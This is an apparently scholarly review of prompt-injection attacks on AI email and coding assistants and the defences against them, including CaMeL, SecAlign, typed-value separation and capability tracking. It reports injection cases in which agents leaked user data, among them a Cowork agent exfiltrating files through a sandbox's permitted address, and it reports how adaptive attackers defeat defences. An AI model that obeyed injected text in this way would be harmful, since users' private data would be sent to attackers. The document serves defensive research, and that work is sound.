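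More capable attackers did better and more capable targets resisted better. What mattered most was the gap between them. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of MMLU-Pro questions a model answered correctly, *A* for the attacker and *T* for the target, and fitted this relationship:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(*A*) − logit(*T*)) − 0.79

Here logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), which turns a proportion into a number with no upper or lower limit. Suppose the attacker scores 62%, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study. The formula gives a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

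If the trend continues, jailbreaking will get harder for human attackers as models become more capable than they are. But attackers can also use a better model, and the researchers warn that each strong open model puts older systems at greater risk. Training can also matter more than the capability gap between attacker and target. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted, possibly because Meta had trained some of them to refuse too readily and at least one to withstand attacks.

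It is less clear whether the formula holds for prompt injection. A jailbreak must get a model to do something it was trained to refuse, but the supplier only asks Alice's assistant for ordinary office work. On *INFUSE*'s fixed attacks, GPT-5 failed about three times as often as the much less capable GPT-5 Nano.

Tests by Gray Swan for Anthropic show that a stronger attacker can greatly raise the success rate of injection attacks. Gray Swan trains Shade, an automated attacker that learns from earlier attempts, against older Claude models and then runs it on newer ones, with 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The Anthropic system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), a document that reports a model's safety tests, gives results for two versions of Shade against Claude Opus 5. The first succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The second, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and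 on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

Both versions had practised on the test scenarios, which a stranger emailing Alice couldn't do. Anthropic therefore treats the second result as a stress test, not a forecast. But the scenarios and the target were the same in both tests, so a low attack success rate may only mean that nobody has yet attacked the model hard enough.

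### Developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results for much newer models, but their tests sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results for indirect attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (2026) gives the same versions' results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions.

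| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol looks the least secure by a small margin on OpenAI's tests and the most secure by a clear margin on Gray Swan's. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results could conclude that capability helps attackers, while one who saw only Gray Swan's could conclude that it helps defenders.

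The ranking of Anthropic's models also reverses between tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against the less capable Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's own tests of web browsing without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

Results can also get worse between releases. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injection, and points to comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. But Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in the browsing test, from 31.5% to 3.70%.

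In Anthropic's July card, Opus 5 was the most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. In the September card, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0% on an enlarged version of the benchmark. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. Anthropic published these comparisons, though Gray Swan ran the September tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without defences specific to injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

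Even a figure reported for one model may partly measure another. Anthropic's services divert some requests that look related to hacking from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the first Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 9.26% mostly measured Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the filter had judged those requests less suspicious. Opus 5's rate on this test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably because more than half of the September requests were diverted in the same way.

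The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models could still reason before answering. The corrected results don't show a consistent benefit from reasoning. Against the stronger version of Shade, reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate for Opus 5 was slightly higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%).

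Companies also differ in what they test. VentureBeat compared the published safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and noted that Meta reports how well its separate filters work on AgentDojo, not how well a model resists attacks in a finished product. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, which would require training several large models with the same recipe and running them in the same software against equally determined attackers.

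### Repeated attempts

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 52 attempts would give a 99% chance. On this calculation, an attacker would need about 18 times as many attempts against Opus 4.5 for the same chance of success, but could still succeed by persisting.

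Measured success rises more slowly than this calculation predicts. The Decoder reported results for Opus 4.5 on another, harder test:

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Eight independent attempts would have done as well.

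One reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed against one assistant in ten, and none succeed against the others. The average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails to one randomly chosen assistant has only about a 10% chance of succeeding even once, because nine times out of ten the target is immune.

Anthropic's July tests of computer use show this kind of clustering. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and beat Opus 5 about 15 times in 2,800. All the successes came from one scenario, whereas about nine scenarios would have had at least one if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success. This is reassuring for Alice if her assistant resembles one of the other 13, but less so for the public, because criminals who don't care whose invoices they receive can write to thousands of people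 and find the weak cases.

Copies of the same email aren't independent attempts. A message that fools one assistant will probably fool many others that run on the same model, and one that fails will often fail elsewhere too. A thousand copies may therefore be closer to one attempt than to a thousand, but if the email works, it could affect a thousand people.

Attackers also learned during the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Successful attacks on most models accumulated at a fairly steady rate, but they sped up against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 when participants discovered widely applicable templates.

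### Attacks on deployed assistants

Dziemian and colleagues cite two 2024 demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that prompt injection works in products people use. In one, an injection caused Microsoft's Copilot to leak personal information. In the other, an injection planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then kept leaking the user's data.

A more recent case involved Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with the files on a user's computer. VentureBeat reports that the security company PromptArmor put a file with hidden instructions in a folder that also contained confidential data. The file looked like a "skill", a document the assistant reads to learn how to do a task. Cowork followed the hidden instructions and sent private data out of the computer. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's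 most capable model.

All three attacks used injected text, but they were researchers' demonstrations, so they aren't evidence of how often criminals succeed. The Cowork case also shows how a restriction outside the model can fail. Cowork ran in a sandbox that limited which internet addresses it could contact, but Anthropic's own service was a permitted address, and the data left through it.

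## What restricting the input costs

When an input language is too powerful to check, LangSec's remedy is to accept a smaller one, as Hansen and Patterson did with a subset of SQL just large enough for a login form. A language model is useful largely because it accepts anything, so restricting its input removes some of that usefulness. Researchers have measured this loss for several restrictions, usually reporting the attack success rate alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks a system completes. The table lists the restrictions from strictest to loosest and shows how each would apply to Alice's assistant.

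| Restriction | What the model acting for Alice receives from an email | Can it do what Bob asks? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed values | Numbers and choices from fixed lists | Only if the developer planned for that kind of request |
| A formal message language | Messages that fit a grammar but may contain free text | Only if Bob's software writes in that language |
| A single-task model | The whole email | Only if handling such requests is its one task |
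| A marked data channel | The whole email, marked as data | Not if it follows its training |

### Numbers and fixed choices

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an assistant between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model uses the tools without seeing that text. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's results only by name. For example, it can have ordinary code show Alice "summary 1", a summary of the supplier's email, without seeing the summary itself. But the privileged model can't choose an action that depends on what an email contains.

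Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, relax this rule slightly. They let the quarantined model send the privileged one whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. They argue that none of these can contain an instruction from an attacker. They tested the idea on three tasks:

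- A shopping agent chooses products partly by their reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the median of each and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reduces each reply to a list of hourly time slots. Ordinary code copies the description of the meeting into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model.
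- A programming agent fixes bugs that users have reported. The quarantined model reads the report and sends the number of the faulty file and the numbers of the faulty lines. The privileged model has to repair the code without reading the report.

| Task | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
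| Scheduling by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The restriction caused no measurable loss of utility in scheduling because the decision depends only on which times suit both people. It eliminated most of the utility in bug fixing because, as Jacob and colleagues explain, the prose of a bug report often contains what a programmer needs to know. They also seem to have left the injections in the bug reports when they measured the defended agent's utility, so part of the loss may have come from injections misleading the quarantined model.

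An attacker can still hijack the quarantined model and make it send false values. For example, a planted review could make it report no support for a good product. Taking the median score protects against this as long as most reviews are honest. If seven reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 and an attacker changes one to 0, the median is still 8. Restricting the input also doesn't stop ordinary lies. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that trades shares based on social media posts, which someone could mislead by posting many complaints about a company.

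A whole number can contain an instruction if it has no upper limit, because software represents characters as numbers and a large enough number can encode an entire email. A model is unlikely to decode such a number and obey it, but a careful developer would limit the range anyway.

With this restriction, Alice's assistant could sort her mail, flag urgent messages and arrange meetings. It could do what Bob asks only if its developer had anticipated requests to forward a document and provided fields for the document and the recipient. If the accountant is in Alice's address book, the recipient can be selected from a list. If not, ordinary code could copy the address from Bob's email without showing it to the privileged model, but then whoever wrote the email would decide where the invoice goes. Any request the developer hadn't foreseen would fail, however reasonable it was, and better models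 wouldn't help because the choices are fixed before the email arrives.

### Letting a hundred characters through

A small amount of free text can restore much of the lost utility. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and a Safe Agent uses the tools. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done and can send it a hint of limited length. The hint can be short because it only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks for its next action. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injections.

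They tested GPT-5.2 on 232 software bugs, with fixed attacks in the bug reports and a limit of 100 characters per hint.

| What the acting model receives | Bugs fixed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Nothing from the report | 0% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

The 62.5% isn't directly comparable with the 14.6% that Jacob and colleagues measured, because the models and the sets of bugs differ. Still, the higher figure suggests that a file number and some line numbers were a poor choice of information to pass on, and that an agent can fix many bugs without reading the full report.

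An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs (4.7%). The attacker had complete control of the Explore Agent, which in a separate test forwarded the attacker's text every time. The detector and the Safe Agent together stopped most of the attacks. Malicious hints got past the detector at least once on 57 bugs, but the Safe Agent usually checked them against the code and fixed the real fault. When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, none succeeded again. Chance therefore played a large part, but an attacker who can try often enough could still succeed.

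In a smaller test, longer hints raised both task completion and attack success. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% undefended, and attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. But in the benchmark's simulated Slack workspace, task completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. In the software tests, running both agents with short hints cost about twice as much as running one.

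Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They rely on their observation that attacks on the latest models tend to need long texts, but an order to send three invoices to a particular address fits easily into 100 characters. A developer can check every value in a list of hourly meeting slots and confirm that none is dangerous, but can't do the same for 100-character strings, because there are about 10¹⁹⁸ of them even on an English keyboard.

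### Messages with a grammar

Agents also exchange messages with other agents, and the designer can choose the language for those messages. O'Connor's *CBCL* defines eight basic types of message, including tell, ask and reply. While running, agents can teach one another further types, which are grouped into dialects. Each new type comes with a template that translates it into basic messages. One sample dialect, for email, has five types.

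A language that its users can extend could easily grow too powerful to check. A template that referred to itself, for instance, might expand forever. CBCL has three rules to prevent this:

- No template can refer to itself, either directly or through other templates.
- Every dialect must declare limits on nesting, expanded length and checking time, which can't exceed 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
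- No dialect can redefine a basic message type.

O'Connor proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. He also proved that the language remains deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. The second proof is needed because combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that isn't. CBCL avoids this by requiring every message in a dialect to begin with the dialect's name, so the parser can select the right rules before reading further.

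These guarantees prevent attacks on the parser, such as a message that two programs interpret differently or a definition that expands until it exhausts the computer's memory. Enforcing them takes almost no time, since the parser handles a simple message in 78 nanoseconds. O'Connor didn't test CBCL with a language model, so he has no figures for utility or resistance to prompt injection.

A message that allows free text can still carry instructions. One of O'Connor's examples tells Bob "The meeting is at 3pm", and the grammar accepts any other words between those quotation marks, including a request for three invoices. O'Connor is right that an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data, but a language model that later reads the quoted words may still obey them. His guarantee covers only the parser and the templates, not what agents do with a message afterwards.

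Hansen and Patterson's login form also had a free-text field, for the password. That field was safe because the database only compared the password with a stored one. The danger of a free-text field therefore depends on what reads it. A designer could remove such fields from CBCL, or hide them from the model that acts, but that model would then receive only typed values again, with the same losses.

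Dialect templates can't add up the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. O'Connor leaves such work to ordinary code outside the language. A bigger problem for Alice is that her correspondents write in English. A model could translate their emails into CBCL, but it would have to read the supplier's text, and the supplier could mislead it.

### A model with one job

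JATMO restricts the model rather than the input. It trains a base model on examples of a single task, and the examples contain no instructions. A model trained this way to summarize should treat "please forward the invoices" as more text to summarize, because it has only been trained to summarize.

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* gives results for three such models. The researchers trained them on 1,500 examples, each pairing three product reviews with a summary by GPT-3.5. They tested each model with 144 injected prompts, half of them instructions to add a particular word to the summary and half instructions to reveal the current date. They estimated the quality of the summaries by their overlap with the reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

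| Model | Overlap with reference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, single-task | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, single-task | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B, single-task | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

The models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack, and the researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between performing a task well and resisting injection. The evidence is weak. Three models would rank in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a poor measure of summary quality, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries.

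The researchers suggest that base models learn some obedience from web pages before anyone trains them to follow instructions, which would plausibly explain why these models still obey at all. Those pages include how-to guides and programming forums, where a request is often followed by what the writer asked for.

If Alice's assistant were a single-task summarizer, it would have no forwarding tool and couldn't send her invoices to anyone. A hijacked summary could still mislead her, for example by describing the supplier's request as routine. She would also have to search her mailbox, write her replies and deal with Bob's request herself. A developer could train a separate model for each of these jobs and let her choose between them, but every new job would require collecting more examples. The method deliberately gives up generality, and better training wouldn't restore it. Better training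 might improve the weak summaries, though, since they came from small models with little training. Earlier studies found that JATMO models could perform their task about as well as instruction-tuned models, but those studies used simpler attacks.

### Text marked as data

Under the loosest restriction, a general model reads the whole email but should follow instructions only from Alice and the developer. StruQ, a method from 2024, put untrusted text in its own message type and used simulated injections to train models to answer the user and ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign, a successor, showed the model two responses to each simulated injection, one that answered the user and one that obeyed the attacker, and trained it to prefer the first.

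SecAlign stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, but Chen and colleagues found that it also cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an ordinary conversation the last instruction is often the user's, and the model gave no response to it.

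Meta-SecAlign, the improved version, puts about half of the injections at the beginning and takes its sample responses from the model being trained instead of an older one. Either change alone left utility at 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%. The undefended Llama scored lower because it often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, which the training happened to stop. This gain over the undefended model probably won't carry over to other models. For Qwen3.6-27B, utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

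Almost all of SecAlign's performance loss therefore came from how its developers trained the model, and very little from the rule against following instructions in data. Learning the rule even helped with one kind of task. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the undefended Llama did so correctly 19.8% of the time, and the Meta-SecAlign version 78.9%.

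*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data inside the model. It divides each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "invoice" then starts with one vector in Alice's request and another in the supplier's email. The application's software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't forge the mark by typing.

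This rotation removes the overlap between the initial vectors of trusted and untrusted text. That overlap was the firmest step in Pant and colleagues' argument that models can't reliably separate the two. But the rotation doesn't enforce the separation they call for, because the rotated vectors still mix with the others in later layers and can still influence a tool call.

Using the rotation, Zverev and colleagues trained several models on ordinary instruction-following examples, without simulated attacks. They compared these with models trained the same way, except that only special tokens and a written explanation marked the data. The table gives averages across the models.

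| Test | Attack success with ordinary markers | Attack success with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of a familiar kind | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of an unfamiliar kind | 45% | 36% |

Utility stayed about the same for most of the models. The improvement was modest and was tested only against attacks fixed in advance, but it came from the change in architecture alone.

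Large commercial developers teach their models to rank instructions by role, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does. Chen and colleagues tested two such models by putting injections in tool output. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. With the hidden instructions from Wu and colleagues' reasoning tests, the rates were 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Other defences may have contributed to these figures, but the results show that a model can ignore injected instructions in office tasks and still follow them in other tasks.

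### The same defences under adaptive attack

Nearly all of these results come from attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who knew how each one worked and had plenty of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

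| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in marked data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Improves on that training | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |

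Meta-SecAlign had allowed 2% of fixed attacks on the same benchmark, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as few as 1%. The defences were tested differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

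These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to Alice would lack, such as seeing how the system responded to each attempt, though the stranger could practise on a copy of the same model. The results remove most of the reason to trust a low figure from fixed attacks, but they don't show that training can never work. Nasr and colleagues point out that training did produce meaningful robustness in image recognition when researchers generated strong new attacks throughout. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple, fixed attacks.

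Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, apply that lesson to prompt injection. During training, they search through up to 240 attempts for a strong attack on each example, and train the model to resist it. They also correct a flaw in the way Meta-SecAlign measures progress. Meta-SecAlign compares the model with its undefended version reading the same injected text, although the undefended version is exactly what the training is meant to get away from. *SecPO* compares it with an ideal model that behaves as though the injection weren't there. Nobody has such a model, but its responses to the training examples are easy to obtain, because the researchers added the injections themselves and can take them out again:

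ideal response to the text with the injection = undefended model's response to the text without it

A made-up case shows the effect. Suppose the injection makes the undefended model nine times as likely to obey the attacker as to answer Alice. Without the injection, it is 99 times as likely to answer Alice as to produce the response the attacker wants. Partway through training, the new model has reached even odds. In a simple version of the method, the strength with which training pushes it further is:

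1 / (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the new model's odds of answering Alice divided by the comparison model's odds. In Meta-SecAlign, the comparison model's odds are 1 to 9, so *r* is 9 and the push is 0.1. In *SecPO*, they are 99 to 1, so *r* is 1/99 and the push is 0.99, about ten times as strong. The difference is greatest for injections that sway the undefended model most.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B this way and gave an adaptive attacker 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the Meta-SecAlign version of the same model. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the new model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks covering tool use, instruction-following, science and mathematics.

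Much of the earlier weakness under adaptive attack therefore also came from the training. But at a rate of 8.8%, a patient attacker succeeds on about one task in eleven. Later attackers may do better. With more practice, Gray Swan's attacker raised its success rate against Claude Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Chen, Peng and colleagues also assume in their main tests that the attacker can't see inside the model. But they have published the model for anyone to download, so an attacker who targets it can look inside.

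### When the task is to obey

A strict ban on obeying untrusted text rules out some tasks that users want done. *SecPO* trains a model towards giving the same response, with the same probability, whether or not the data contains an instruction. Suppose Alice types, "Do what Bob asks in his email," and the email counts as data. Bob might ask the assistant to send the March invoice to the accountant, or to delete it. A model that fully met this target would send the invoice with the same probability in both cases, and also if Bob asked for nothing, so it couldn't reliably do what Bob asks. Better training wouldn't solve this, because it would only make the model follow the ban more exactly.

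The researchers knowingly leave out tasks that require the model to follow instructions in the data. Chen, Peng and colleagues define prompt injection to exclude cases in which the model should follow such instructions because they fit the user's request. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email client in which the contents of emails are always data. The small losses of utility in these studies therefore cover only tasks that can be done without following instructions in the data. They don't include what someone who wants to delegate would lose.

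Many tasks depend on untrusted text without requiring the model to obey it. One AgentDojo task asks the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the user's rent payment accordingly. If the notice gives a new rent as a fact, the instruction to act on it comes from the user, so a model that ignores all instructions in data can still do the task. But a forged notice that gives a new bank account as a fact can also mislead that model. The supplier's email to Alice mentions that the billing department has moved. If she asked her assistant to update her suppliers' details, the assistant could do the damage without obeying any instruction from the supplier.

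A developer could instead move Bob's email into the trusted channel when Alice delegates to him. Chen, Peng and colleagues count email from someone the user knows as a usually trusted input. The assistant could then do what Bob asks, but it would treat everything in his email as an order from Alice, including anything written by someone who had broken into his account, or the supplier's message if Bob had pasted it below his own. Alice wanted to delegate only one errand concerning one invoice. A label that marks text as trusted or untrusted can't express that limit, so something has to check what the assistant does with the invoice.

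## Keeping the model general and restricting its actions

If someone specifies that Alice's delegation covers only one invoice, software that checks each action can enforce that limit. The model can then read any text, while ordinary code around it restricts what that text can cause. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

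### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL extends Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that uses the tools never sees untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose Alice types, "Send the March invoice to the accountant whose address is in Bob's latest email."

1. The privileged model receives Alice's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
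2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The plan specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. These labels follow the value into anything the program computes from it.
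5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy either allows the call or denies it and gives a reason.

A simplified plan for Alice's request could look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", email, EmailAddress)
invoice = find_file("March invoice")
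send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The privileged model writes the last line without knowing the address. If someone has broken into Bob's account and added an order to send every invoice to a stranger, the order can't add a second attachment or another sending step to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the stranger's address. The policy is there to catch this. If the firm allows a file to go only to people on its list of readers, the interpreter blocks sending the invoice to an unknown address, or asks Alice first.

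When Alice asks only for a summary of her new mail, the plan contains no sending step, so the supplier's email can distort the summary but can't get the invoices sent.

"Do what Bob asks in his email" is much harder, because the privileged model has to write the plan before anything reads the email. It can include branches for foreseeable requests, but it can also write a plan that is too general. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this from runs of CaMeL without its policy checks. One task in AgentDojo's simulated bank tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, and the attacker's instruction in the file succeeded. The plan was acting as an interpreter that ran the file as a program, which is how LangSec describes all software that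 processes input.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policy on every tool call.

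Neither part requires the quarantined model to resist injection. An attacker who practises on a copy of that model may get better at fooling it, but can't add a sending step to a plan that has none. This is a stronger kind of assurance than a low attack success rate.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change doesn't happen, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, and the program can email its value to anyone. An attacker's email can't insert this code into a plan, but the privileged model could write something similar by accident. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that avoids such leaks and proved it secure in Lean, except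 for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to confine an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

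| Pattern | What it forbids | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the results of tool calls to the model | Nothing, but the model can't summarize mail either |
| Plan-then-execute | Changing the list of tool calls after reading untrusted text | Alter the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | Giving tools to the models that read documents, or letting one document affect how they read another | Get itself misclassified |
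| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute, used by CaMeL | Changing the program after reading untrusted text | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | Keeping the user's prompt in view after the model has turned it into a request | Whatever it could do before, because this pattern is aimed at malicious prompts |

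In their map-reduce example, an agent has to find the month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself labeled an invoice, but it can't cause any other file to be sent.

All six patterns keep the model general but limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think agents that can do arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They expect an email assistant to lose little from these limits, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text.

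One of their own examples shows the limits of this reasoning. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, drawing on other recent emails. The plan is always to read the message, search the mailbox and reply, so an attacker doesn't need to change it. If Alice made this request about the supplier's email, the assistant could send the three invoices while following its plan exactly.

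### A recognizer for actions

A recognizer in front of a language model would have nothing to reject, so action-level defences put it after the model, where it checks plans and tool calls. These have grammars, and developers can define which plans and calls are acceptable. A policy that compares a recipient with a list of permitted readers is decidable, so it meets the condition for an exact monitor.

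Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend three remedies of this kind. The first is strict types for the model's output. Many applications ask the model for JSON in a certain format and try to convert whatever comes back, which can leave later code with missing values. A strict type checker rejects a malformed answer. Alternatively, an automaton can restrict the model as it writes, so it can produce only strings in the required language. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest extending types to include arbitrary conditions, such as requiring a recipient to be in Alice's address book.

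They also propose formal verification, in which an AI system would prove that its code meets a specification. When a policy is too hard to enforce, they recommend a sandbox, such as a temporary copy of a database or a computer with no network connection. A mistaken deletion then affects only the copy. Sandboxing is less useful for email, because Alice's message has to leave the sandbox to reach anyone.

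As a compromise, *Kairos* (2026) proposes holding an agent's effects at the system boundary. Qwen3.6-35B completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with this protection and 87.0% without it. The loss grows when later steps depend on held effects. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

Compilers already contain recognizers for programs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to check an agent's code. The agent writes in a safe subset of the language Scala, where every file or network connection is a capability, like the references Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities. The agent can therefore convert a secret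 contract to capital letters, but if its function also writes the text to a file, the compiler rejects the code before any of it runs.

Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, this agent can read untrusted text and then write more code, so it can adapt to what it finds. An injection may influence that code, but the compiler applies the same checks to it. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance. Garby and colleagues report that the system resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in AgentDojo, though these were fixed attacks.

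Because of Rice's theorem, these checkers work with restricted languages and reject some harmless programs. CaMeL's version of Python excludes arbitrary "while" loops, which lets Nikolaou and colleagues translate a plan into a finite-state machine and check every path through it before the agent calls any tool. One of their rules is that an agent must never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. Their checker assumes that a loop may stop after any number of repetitions, so it may reject a safe plan. When a plan fails, the checker produces a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. The designers apply LangSec's principle of minimal computational power to the language of plans but leave the language of emails unrestricted.

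### The cost in tasks, time and approvals

Independent tests on AgentDojo confirm that CaMeL blocks attacks but show a large loss of utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, completed 59. The *SecureClaw* tests required adapting CaMeL's code, which may have lowered its score, but *Kairos* also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks.

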